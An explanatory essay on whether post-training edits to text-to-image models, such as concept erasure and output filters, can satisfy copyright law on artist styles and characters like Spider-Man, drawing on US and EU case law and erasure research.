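# Whether editing a trained image model can satisfy copyright law on artist styles and characters

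## What a post-training edit is, and where copyright law can object

Text-to-image AI models produce pictures from written descriptions. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, many of them under copyright, and the finished models can often draw famous characters or imitate a living artist's style. A post-training edit is any change a developer makes to a finished model, short of retraining it from scratch, to stop it producing certain content. When the target is a visual concept, such as an artist's style or a character, researchers call the edit concept erasure. The term covers changes to the model itself and to its internal activity, but not filters around it.

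Suppose a developer has trained a model that draws Spider-Man whenever a user asks for him. Marvel's lawyers complain, and the developer edits the model so that the same request produces an anonymous man in a mask. This example resembles a real case. In June 2025 Disney, Marvel and Universal sued Midjourney, which runs one of the best-known image generators. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) likens the service to a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. According to eWeek, the studios allege that even the prompt "superhero fight scene", which names no character, returned two recognisable versions of Spider-Man.

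### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

Stable Diffusion, the model most often used in erasure research, is a diffusion model. To train one, a developer takes an image x₀ with caption c and adds random noise ε, producing a noisy image xₜ at noise level t. A neural network f then estimates the noise from xₜ, t and c. Training adjusts f to minimize the average squared error ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖² over the whole collection. A network that can estimate noise can also help subtract it, which is how such models produce new images from pure noise and a caption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a pre-publication report on generative AI training.

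A network stores what it learns in training in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The Copyright Office gives the example of the function 2x + 5, which has the structure ax + b and the parameters 2 and 5. Other parameters would give other results. A network's weights start out random, and each batch of training examples shifts them slightly to reduce the error. Stable Diffusion 2.0 has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 5 billion pairs of captions and images, according to *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how the words of a prompt influence the picture. The parameters contain no known entry for Spider-Man that a developer could look up and delete like a row in a database.

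To generate an image, the program first converts the prompt into numbers with a text encoder. It then draws a field of random noise in a compressed form known as a latent, and the network repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it until an image emerges. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes how the text enters at each pass through "cross-attention" layers, which connect the words with the developing image. A setting called the guidance scale determines how strongly the words control the image. A decoder then expands the latent into a full-size picture. The program does not access the training images during any of these steps. Joanna Smith, an English High Court judge, made the same observation about Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a suit that the photo agency Getty Images brought against the model's developer.

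Captions teach a model to link a character to its name, but they can also link the character to other words. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) notes that the developers of DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 trained those models partly on captions written by other AI models. Such a caption may well describe a masked man in red and blue without mentioning Spider-Man, and even a human caption may say only "superhero". This would help explain the "superhero fight scene" result, and it means that an edit targeting a name may not stop other prompts from producing the character.

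### Four ways to deal with unwanted content

The most thorough way to remove Spider-Man from an image model is retraining, which means taking the images of him out of the collection and training a new model on the rest. It is also the most expensive way, because it discards the earlier training run. Someone must also decide which images count as Spider-Man, which is obvious for a film still but harder for a snapshot of a child in a Halloween costume.

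Editing the weights of an existing model takes far less computation than training a new one. Some methods train the model a little further, and others calculate the new weights directly. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a single calculation meant to erase artistic styles, copyrighted characters or celebrity likenesses. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) tried to erase Mario, the video-game character, while preserving ten others. Training on a wider variety of prompts improved on two existing methods, lowering a score for how much of Mario's identity survived in the pictures from 11.03 to 6.00 in one comparison and from 12.70 to 8.60 in the other.

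A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and steer the model's activity during generation. Extra software finds the internal pattern associated with Spider-Man and weakens it, or changes the path the model follows as it removes noise. Some of these methods use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into separate features. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) is one recent example. It cites several related methods, including TraSCE, which steers the denoising path, and SAFREE, which requires no training.

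The remaining option is filtering. A prompt filter intercepts a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Hidden system instructions serve a similar purpose. The Copyright Office quotes what appear to be ChatGPT's, which told it not to imitate artists whose latest work dates from after 1912 and to rewrite requests for copyrighted characters so that they described somebody else. Disney and Universal's complaint says Midjourney could easily stop the alleged infringement, and lists rejecting prompts and screening outputs as readily available measures.

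These four interventions serve two goals. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and strictly, only retraining without the data achieves it. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whether or not the information is still in the weights. Weight edits, steering and filters all suppress. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and groups model edits with filters, although an edit does alter the weights. Some methods approximate removal with a mathematical guarantee, but researchers developed nearly all of them for models that classify inputs, not ones that generate images.

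The terms "erasure" and "unlearning" obscure the distinction between removal and suppression. They suggest removal, but researchers usually measure success by prompting the edited model and checking its output. The Mario scores are therefore evidence only of suppression, and the suppression is incomplete. Removal also does not guarantee suppression. A model retrained without any official images of Spider-Man might still draw him because it had learned his appearance from photographs of costumes.

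It also matters whether the developer releases the model's weights. Midjourney sells access to a service that it runs. Stability AI, like Meta and several others, has published weights that anyone can download, run and train further. An edit to the weights is included in the download, but steering and filters are additional software that the person running the model can leave out.

### Three places where a claim can attach

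Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, adapt it and communicate it to the public. The US statute calls adaptations "derivative works" and splits communication into distribution, public performance and public display. Copyright protects the particular form of a work, not the ideas or general style behind it. To make a basic case of infringement in the United States, a claimant must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. An inexact copy still infringes if it takes enough of the protected expression to be substantially similar.

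Two exceptions to these rights often come up in disputes over training. Fair use is a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The European Union's text and data mining exception permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out.

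A copyright claim can target the copies a developer makes for training. Developers download images, convert them, move them to faster storage and feed them to the network in batches. The Copyright Office's view is that assembling such a dataset clearly implicates the right of reproduction, and that deleting the files later does not improve the developer's position on infringement. This copying happens before any edit, and changing the weights does not undo it. In the Midjourney case, the copies have become evidence. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), an order of 29 September 2026 requires the company to copy all the images and video behind versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. Where the training took place also matters. Getty dropped the training part of its English claim because it lacked evidence that Stability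 AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom.

The weights are a less obvious target for a copyright claim. A model sometimes memorises a training work, meaning that it retains the work so closely that it can reproduce all or a substantial part of it. The Copyright Office considers that the weights can then amount to a copy, just as a compressed image file is a copy although it contains only numbers. On this view, whether they do depends on whether the model has retained substantial protectable expression from the work. If it has, a company that merely downloads and copies the weights may infringe as well. Under English law, by contrast, the judge, Smith, held that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy and do not store one, in a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Getty had not argued that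 the model stored its photographs, only that making the weights would have infringed had it happened in Britain. If the original weights held a copy of Spider-Man, assessing the edited model requires knowing whether the edit destroyed that copy or only made it harder to retrieve.

Outputs are the most familiar of the three targets, because a court can compare two pictures side by side. The Copyright Office thinks near-exact replicas of film stills or protected characters likely infringe the reproduction right, and also the adaptation right where they alter the original. Disney and Universal's complaint relies heavily on such comparisons. It describes a subscriber who asks for Darth Vader in some setting and receives a high-quality picture of him to download. An edit affects outputs more directly than the other two targets, since fewer pictures of Spider-Man mean fewer potential infringements.

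### Four meanings of "compliance"

A developer who calls an edited model compliant may mean any of four things, and an edit that succeeds in one sense can fail in another.

Satisfying copyright law most naturally means that the developer does not infringe from now on. In the Getty case, Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced the allegedly infringing pictures, and Getty dropped its claim over outputs because it accepted that it had substantially obtained what it wanted on that point. But the block covered only the prompts in evidence, and users can enter an unlimited number of others. For the model that no longer draws Spider-Man on request, the question is whether anything the developer still does with it, including keeping and distributing the weights, infringes Marvel's rights.

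Compliance can also mean obeying an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, with penalties for disobedience. Whether an edit complies depends on the wording of the order. Georgetown Law reports that the studios want the court to bar Midjourney from offering image generation without copyright protections. An order in those terms would leave room for argument about which protections suffice. A suit by music publishers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a loose precedent. The two sides agreed to an order that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails designed to prevent infringing outputs and provides a way to settle later disputes over how well they work. US law also provides for the destruction of infringing articles, which is a very different demand, so whether the Spider-Man edit would satisfy an order to prevent infringing pictures is a separate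 question from whether it would satisfy an order to destroy infringing copies.

A regulator's requirements may be unrelated to any lawsuit. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Duties to delete are better established in privacy law, where individuals can demand the erasure of their personal data and, as Bogen and colleagues point out, regulators may even seek the deletion of an entire model. Those powers concern personal data and do not automatically extend to drawings of a superhero. If a regulator did ask what the developer had done about Spider-Man, the open questions would be whether the edit satisfied the duty and how the developer could prove that it worked.

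The last meaning concerns damages for images already generated. An edit cannot recall those images, but it may affect what the developer pays for them. US courts can award higher statutory damages for wilful infringement, and the complaint against Midjourney makes a case for them by alleging that the company ignored requests to adopt protective measures and kept releasing new versions. Should the developer of the edited model owe Marvel less for the earlier pictures of Spider-Man because it acted once it received the complaint, or does the edit mainly help Marvel by showing that the developer could have acted sooner?

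## What the law protects in a style and in a character

Copyright protects a work's form but not the ideas behind it, a rule known as the idea/expression distinction. Marvel's copyrights therefore cover Spider-Man but not masked heroes in general, and Marvel can object to a picture only if it takes something they cover. For the same reason, no painter owns a way of painting.

### Where the distinction comes from

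Lawyers usually trace the rule to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had published a book explaining a bookkeeping system that fitted a day's, week's or month's accounts onto one page or two facing pages. Baker sold account books that achieved similar results with different columns and headings. The heir to Selden's copyrights sued, arguing that nobody could use the system without copying the ruled forms in the book, and won in the lower court. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Joseph Bradley reasoned that copyright in a book about a method gives no exclusive right to use the method. Anyone who wants that right must get a patent, which the Patent Office grants only after examining the claim.

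In Bradley's examples from painting, an author can have copyright in a treatise on mixing colours or drawing in perspective, but readers remain free to use the methods it describes. By the same reasoning, a painter who discovers how to render a night sky in thick, swirling strokes cannot stop others from doing it. Bradley treated pictures made to give pleasure differently, however, because "their form is their essence". The decision therefore lets anyone use a painter's technique but does not permit them to copy a particular painting.

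Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, under which copyright never extends to an "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Style is not on the list, so a lawyer who claims that copyright doesn't protect a style has to argue that it is a method or a concept, or that it is too general to count as expression. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, commits its members to a similar rule. Its Article 9(2), quoted in UNCTAD's *Copyright Works*, protects expressions but not "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such".

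None of these texts explains how to tell where idea ends and expression begins. The best-known attempt is by the appeals judge Learned Hand (1930), in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*. Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play about a Jewish man who secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, and sued over a film in which the children of feuding Jewish and Irish families marry. Hand pointed out that any work can be described in increasingly general terms by leaving out more and more of the incident, until perhaps only a bare statement of what the play is about remains. Protection must stop at some level of generality, or the playwright would own her ideas, but Hand wrote that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." The film company won because the play and the film had in common only a quarrel between two fathers, a marriage, grandchildren and a reconciliation.

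Spider-Man can also be described at increasing levels of generality. The most specific level is a single comic panel. Removing the pose and setting leaves a lean man in a red and blue suit covered in web lines, with large white eyes, who swings between buildings on threads from his wrists. A more general description is a masked acrobat with the powers of an animal, and a still more general one is a costumed crime-fighter. Marvel's rights cover the panel and very probably the man in the web-lined suit, but nobody owns the idea of a costumed crime-fighter. An artist's style belongs near the general end of such a series because it is what the artist's pictures have in common apart from their individual subjects, compositions and details.

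Hand also rejected a chart in which the playwright had matched the characters of the two works by their emotions. He thought the adjectives were too general to be useful, and that a court should judge more as a spectator would, from the whole impression of each character. Erasure researchers often score an edited model automatically, by how closely its pictures match a text label. This method is more like the playwright's chart than a spectator's judgment, so a low score does not establish that a court would find no copying.

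### How a picture in a free style can still infringe

Saul Steinberg's 1976 cover for *The New Yorker* shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of America and the Pacific shrunk to a strip beyond the Hudson River. Columbia Pictures later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the view east, across the Atlantic to Moscow. Columbia's art director had bought a copy of Steinberg's picture and told the artist he hired to use it. The judge found for Steinberg without a trial in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (Stanton, 1987).

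Stanton applied the substantial similarity test, under which the New York federal courts asked whether an average lay observer would recognise that the copy came from the original. The two sides agreed that anyone may draw a map of the world as a self-centred city-dweller sees it. Steinberg also conceded that others had published many posters showing other places in the same manner.

Stanton gave style some weight, calling it "one ingredient" of expression, but most of the opinion deals with details. Both artists drew the view straight down a wide two-way cross street, although most cross streets in New York are one-way. The water towers, the cars and the red sign above a parking lot in one picture could be mistaken for those in the other. Steinberg had invented the buildings, so Columbia could not explain the resemblance by saying that both artists had drawn the same real street. The poster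 even repeated the errors in Steinberg's shadows. A poster that borrowed only the sketchy line and the joke about perspective would have been much easier to defend.

If someone asks an image model for a map of Tokyo in the style of Saul Steinberg, the model might borrow only his style, or it might also copy the water towers and façades from his 1976 cover. The same prompt can produce a lawful picture or an infringing one, and a court would have to compare the result with Steinberg's own work to tell which it was. An edit that stops the model responding to Steinberg's name suppresses both kinds of picture.

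A claimant without direct evidence of copying can rely on the defendant's access to the work and similarities between the two pictures. If the developer trained the model on the claimant's picture, access is easy to prove. Stanton added that proof of access lowers the degree of similarity a claimant must show. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, abandoned that rule in 2020, so a training record there can help prove copying but does not lower the degree of similarity required.

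### Which characters copyright protects

The Ninth Circuit's test for characters comes from a dispute over a car. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film and sold them for about $90,000 each. Towle argued that copyright did not protect the Batmobile as it appeared in either. Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, drew three requirements from earlier cases:

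- The character must generally have physical as well as conceptual qualities.
- It must be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, with consistent traits, though its appearance may vary.
- It must be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression.

James Bond qualifies for copyright protection because his marksmanship, sophistication and taste in martinis stay the same whichever actor plays him. Godzilla qualifies because it is always a gigantic, fire-breathing, prehistoric dinosaur. A masked magician in ordinary magician's clothes does not qualify. The court held that the Batmobile qualified, and Towle lost.

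Spider-Man should easily qualify for copyright protection as a character. He has a physical form, and his powers, his secret identity as Peter Parker and his sense of guilt have stayed largely the same across decades of comics, cartoons and films, even when he wears a black suit. His web-patterned costume and the way he moves distinguish him from a generic masked hero.

Passing the test makes a character protectable, but Marvel must still show that a given picture takes enough of Spider-Man. Two cases about Superman suggest how much is enough. In 1940 the federal appeals court in New York held that a rival comic infringed with Wonderman, who hid a skin-tight costume under ordinary clothes and performed the same feats as Superman, even though his costume was red and Superman's was blue. In 1983 the same court ruled for the makers of *The Greatest American Hero*, a television series about a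 clumsy teacher who flies badly in a red suit and cape, although it plainly played on Superman. An anonymous masked man drawn by the edited model could infringe, as Wonderman did, or be lawful, as the teacher was. If he still wears web lines on red and blue, the fact that the user never typed "Spider-Man" will not help the developer much.

Copyright in a character also expires one version at a time. *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse, entered the US public domain on 1 January 2024. Anyone in the United States may now draw that version of Mickey, but original features from later works stay protected until the copyrights in those works expire. A federal appeals court applied the same rule to Sherlock Holmes in 2014. Spider-Man first appeared in 1962, so the US copyright in that version lasts until the end of 2057. An edit that targets the words "Mickey Mouse"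 will tend to suppress the 1928 version along with the later ones, unless the developer takes care to preserve it.

### The European tests

EU law also does not protect ideas, but it tests for infringement differently. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on two furniture disputes, one over dining tables and the other over a modular storage system. According to the court's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a national court must ask whether the defendant has recognisably reproduced creative elements of the protected work, not whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression. *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection of works*, a commentary on the ruling, adds that shared trends or artistic movements are irrelevant unless the defendant has taken specific original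 elements.

The court was interpreting the general copyright directive, so its reasoning should extend to illustrations. If it does, the ruling favours a developer whose model only imitates a style, since "it looks like a Steinberg" describes an overall impression. The ruling helps the developer less when a picture looks nothing like a Marvel comic but has a recognisable Spider-Man mask in one corner, because copying even a small part can infringe if that part reflects the author's own creative choices.

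The EU also has an exception for pastiche, which the Court of Justice defined in April 2026. The case concerned a two-second sample of a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, which the producer Moses Pelham looped in a hip-hop song. According to Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), a pastiche must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and use the work's protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. In September 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice applied the exception to the song. Hayes' *BGH erlaubt Kraftwerk-Sampling als Pastiche seit 7. Juni 2021* (2026) reports that Pelham's use counts as pastiche from 7 June 2021, when Germany's own pastiche provision took effect.

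A picture of Spider-Man as a weary commuter, made as a joke about superhero films, could well qualify as pastiche, but one of him crouching on a rooftop, as he does in countless comics, probably would not. The Court of Justice did not require the maker to have intended a pastiche. *From Sampling to Generative AI*, a scholarly comment on the judgment, suggests that the ruling may have far-reaching implications for AI-generated outputs. A model's lack of intention might not rule out the exception, although a court would still have to find the dialogue in the picture.

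The Court of Justice has not yet applied any of this to generated images. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concerns a chatbot that used news articles in its answers. Szpunar (2026) gave the court an advisory opinion in that case on 3 November 2026.

US law protects some parodies as fair use, but a parody must at least partly target the work it copies. Stanton rejected the defence in Steinberg's case because Columbia's poster did not make fun of the magazine cover. In both legal systems, whether the parody defence applies depends on how the new picture uses the old one. A developer cannot know this when editing a model, because the picture does not exist yet.

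### Duties about style that come from elsewhere

An artist who cannot use copyright against an imitator may have other legal claims. The Lanham Act, the US federal statute on trade marks and unfair competition, prohibits false endorsement, or misleading buyers into thinking that someone approved a product. In 1992 the singer Tom Waits kept most of a damages award against Frito-Lay, which had advertised corn chips with an imitation of his voice. Because the wrong in such a case is the confusion, a developer that uses a painter's name to advertise its model is more exposed to a claim than one whose model can merely imitate her.

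The Lanham Act also protects trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognise where a product comes from. In 1992 a New York federal court relied on it to stop the sale of prints that closely imitated Itzchak Tarkay's paintings of women in cafés. Such claims are difficult because buyers must associate the look with a single source, and it must not be functional. The Supreme Court has also warned against using the Lanham Act to extend copyright. A group of artists has nevertheless brought claims of both kinds against Midjourney.

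Characters can also be trade marks, and a September 2026 ruling on IKEA suggests how that could matter for parody in Europe. The Flemish party Vlaams Belang had presented its immigration programme as the "IKEA-PLAN", with figures resembling those in the company's assembly instructions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-298/23* (2026), a party using a well-known mark in this way must show that its freedom of expression outweighs the owner's interests. The court doubted that Vlaams Belang could do so but left the decision to the Belgian judges. A user who borrows Spider-Man for a political joke might satisfy the pastiche exception and still face a trade mark claim.

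Publicity rights, which in the United States come mainly from state law, let people control the commercial use of their name, likeness and often voice. They help an artist whose name is used in an advertisement more than one whose style is imitated in a picture. Moral rights, chiefly the rights to receive credit and to object to distortion, protect an artist's personal connection to a work. TRIPS does not require countries to protect moral rights, so they vary from country to country. US law gives visual artists a narrow right to stop others from naming them as the author of a work they did not create, which might cover a forged signature but not an unsigned imitation.

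Developers can also take on duties voluntarily. A stock-image library might license its pictures for training on condition that the model does not imitate named contributors, which would bind the developer by contract. OpenAI announced in 2023 that its DALL-E 3 model would decline requests for images in the style of a living artist. When images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli spread online in March 2025, OpenAI said that it still refused the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. A company can withdraw a promise like that, but making it publicly and failing to keep it could count as a deceptive practice under US consumer law. An edit aimed at a style fits a promise of this kind better than it fits any other duty described here.

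### Market dilution and proposals for new law

Artists who argue market dilution accept that anyone may use a style, but they object to the training. Developers in the United States often defend the copies they made for training as fair use, and one of the four fair use factors is the effect on the market for the original. The artists argue that this effect should include competition from many new pictures in the same genre or manner, even if none of them copies a particular work.

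The US Copyright Office accepted this reasoning in its 2025 report on training, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about it. Vince Chhabria, in a suit by authors against Meta, thought that dilution would often be decisive but found that these authors had presented no meaningful evidence of it. William Alsup, in a suit against Anthropic, compared the argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. In 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still called dilution an "unsettled copyright theory".

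If the theory prevails, an edit would address only part of it. An illustrator loses less work to direct imitation when a model no longer responds to her name, but the model can still produce any number of children's book pictures that compete with hers and with those of every other illustrator in the training data. The edit might help the developer most where the artist can show that buyers used her name to get substitutes for her work.

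Some artists want a direct right over style. The Copyright Office considered the idea in its July 2024 report on digital replicas, meaning realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. It recommended a new federal law against unauthorised replicas but advised against including artistic style. The Office took the artists' concerns seriously, but cited the copyright and Lanham Act claims they already have and the policy reasons against giving anyone property in a style. It said that it might reconsider if existing law proved inadequate. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would likewise create a right in a person's voice and visual likeness but not in their artistic style.

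### The legal target and the erasure target

Researchers often test erasure on Van Gogh's style, probably because it is easy to recognise. He is an odd choice for illustrating copyright compliance, because he died in 1890 and his paintings are in the public domain. The table compares erasing his name with erasing Spider-Man's.

| | Erasing "Van Gogh" | Erasing "Spider-Man" |
|---|---|---|
| What copyright forbids | Nothing in his own work. For a living artist, copying protected expression from particular pictures, but not the general manner | Copying the character's protected expression, subject to fair use in the US and exceptions such as pastiche in the EU |
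| What the edit aims to delete | The model's response to the name: brushstrokes, colours and contours, and often the famous paintings as well | The model's response to the name: the suit, the mask and the poses |
| Where it takes too much | *The Starry Night*, which anyone may copy, and new pictures in a free style | Parody, pastiche and criticism, and pictures that Marvel has licensed |
| Where it takes too little | Prompts that describe thick, swirling strokes without naming him | Prompts such as "superhero fight scene" that produce him unnamed |

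The Van Gogh edit and the Spider-Man edit can both fail by removing too little, and a researcher could record the same score for each. The Van Gogh failure is technical and breaks no copyright rule, but the Spider-Man failure may result in an infringing picture.

The mismatch arises because a court applying copyright law compares a picture with an earlier work and then considers circumstances, such as the purpose of the new picture or whether the owner gave permission, while a concept edit changes a general association inside the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can exclude a specific copyrighted image of Spider-Man from the training data, but that "Spiderman" as a concept is a pattern the model has learned from many different images. They see no obvious way to turn the open-ended aim of editing a concept into a task for an algorithm. A developer has to choose prompts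 or sample pictures to represent the concept, and no court has approved that choice.

Styles may be harder to isolate than other concepts. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) took models edited by other methods, copied their 16 cross-attention layers one at a time into the original model, and measured how much each layer alone suppressed the target. They tested more than 70 targets in each of three categories. The most influential layer accounted for about 21% of the total effect for artist styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. Because styles and objects are so close, the results support a difference of degree more than the paper's claim that styles need a different approach. The study did not test fictional characters. Spider-Man might be closer to the celebrities because his costume is fixed, but that is a guess. Zhang and colleagues also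 found that erasing a style had further-reaching side effects on unrelated concepts.

A developer could bring the edit closer to what copyright protects. For a living artist, the edit would target the individual pictures that the model reproduces and leave the style alone, which would satisfy few of the artists who object to imitation. For Spider-Man, it would target the costume and figure under any prompt, whether or not the prompt names him. The more thoroughly the edit suppressed them, the more lawful parodies it would prevent.

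## The view that blocking infringing outputs is enough

A developer defending the Spider-Man edit can argue that only the model's outputs matter. Marvel earns money from Spider-Man because people pay to see him, so a copy harms Marvel when somebody looks at it instead of buying a comic or a licence. On this view, if users can no longer generate images of him, Marvel has lost nothing that copyright exists to protect, and whatever remains in the weights matters no more than an illustrator's memory of the comics she read as a child.

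US appeals courts have accepted similar reasoning in cases about video games and book search. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Accolade, which had copied the code of several Sega games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Accolade's games competed with Sega's but used almost none of that code. In 2015 the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search engine that showed users only short snippets. Google had permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and the judges relied on such limits when they found that the search engine did not replace the books. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this kind of copying "non-expressive use", because a machine processes the work but nobody reads it.

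The view is also convenient for judges, who could decide cases by comparing pictures, as they have for well over a century, without having to work out what a model's parameters contain.

### Output controls in the 2025 fair use rulings

The two federal judges who disagreed about market dilution in June 2025 also considered output controls in the same rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors objected to the use of their books to train Claude. William Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. But Anthropic used software to filter users' prompts and the model's replies, and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy. Alsup compared the software to Google's limits on snippets and held that the training was fair use. He wrote that the authors would have "a different case" if users had seen infringing text.

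*Bartz* is the best US authority for the output view, since Judge Alsup assumed that the model held near-copies and still found the training to be fair use. It offers little guidance on how effective a filter must be, because the plaintiffs did not dispute that the filter worked and Alsup had no reason to measure it.

The control in *Kadrey v. Meta* was closer to a post-training edit. Meta had trained its Llama models further to stop them from reproducing memorised text. Meta's expert then tried prompts designed to defeat this training, and could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to compete with them by copying, and ruled for Meta.

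Chhabria's ruling protects a developer less than that result suggests. The control addressed only the complaint that readers might get the books from Llama for free. It did not address the market dilution argument, which failed for lack of evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Chhabria warned that AI training would not be fair use in many circumstances. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, predicts that the next cases will depend on evidence of market harm.

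The US Copyright Office had reached a similar position a month earlier, in its report on generative AI training. It discussed guardrails mainly under the third fair use factor, the amount of the work taken. Developers usually copy whole works to train a model, which would normally count against them. The Office thought this might count for less where effective guardrails stop the model from producing protected material from its training data, and it too cited the Google case. On this approach, an effective guardrail improves the developer's position on one of the four factors.

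The Office also rejected the comparison with a person's memory. It pointed out that people retain imperfect impressions of what they have seen, while developers train models on exact copies and the models can produce new material at enormous speed and scale. An illustrator who grew up on Spider-Man comics can draw a few pictures a week, while a model trained on the same comics can serve millions of users. Even if the model's controls miss only a small share of infringing images, it can do much more damage than one illustrator who copies.

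### A tool with clean outputs that still lost

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on a search engine for case law built by ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed. Users typed in a legal question, and the software replied with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. Nobody holds copyright in those opinions, so ROSS did not need to filter its outputs. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case tracker, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ROSS asked the court whether fair use protects internal copying for a tool that produces "only non-infringing outputs".

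The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against ROSS. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, ROSS trained its software on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question, several passages from opinions, and a grade for how well each passage answered the question. The contractor's staff wrote the questions using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a case, written by Westlaw's editors. The trial judge had found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied.

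Montgomery-Reeves found it decisive that ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched. The harm came from the rival product that the copying helped build, even though no ROSS customer ever saw a headnote.

The ruling makes it hard to argue, at least in those three states, that clean outputs are always enough. Its reach beyond them is uncertain. Courts in California, where the studios are suing Midjourney, do not have to follow it. The judges also stressed that ROSS's software was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately. The rights holders' group Copyright Alliance published a commentary titled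 *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

If they did, the reasoning would probably help illustrators more than Marvel. A developer that trains on an illustrator's work and then sells pictures to the magazines she works for is in roughly ROSS's position, even if no picture copies hers. As with market dilution, an edit aimed at her name leaves most of that competition intact. An effective edit would prevent Marvel's most obvious loss, the sale of unlicensed pictures of Spider-Man. The comparison with ROSS is imperfect, because ROSS set out to replace one service and an image model competes with nearly everyone who draws.

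### Guardrails on lyrics in Concord v. Anthropic

The music publishers' suit against Anthropic has tested output controls for longer than any other US case. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails on its existing and new models against reproducing lyrics. The agreement covers Claude's input and output text and does not require Anthropic to change any weights.

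The publishers also sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. They did not ask for existing models to be retrained or withdrawn. Lee denied the request on 25 March 2025. Li, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement*, quotes her concern about the "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding scope" of the works involved. The publishers had not specified how many songs the order would cover or given Anthropic a definite way to tell whether it was complying.

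Lee also found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. The publishers argued that the training damaged their reputation, but she thought the damage they described came largely from Claude's outputs, which the January agreement already addressed. They also argued that training reduced the fees they earned from lyric websites. Lee found too little support for this, partly because those websites do not compete with Claude, and thought damages could compensate for any loss.

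The guardrails helped Anthropic defeat the wider order because they had already dealt with the harm that was easiest to show. An image developer might gain the same advantage by editing its model before an injunction hearing. Li concludes that the obstacle was the lack of clear and manageable terms, not the technology, so the ruling is not evidence that courts consider changes to a model impractical. An order about one character with a well-known costume would be much easier to define than one about a growing catalogue of songs.

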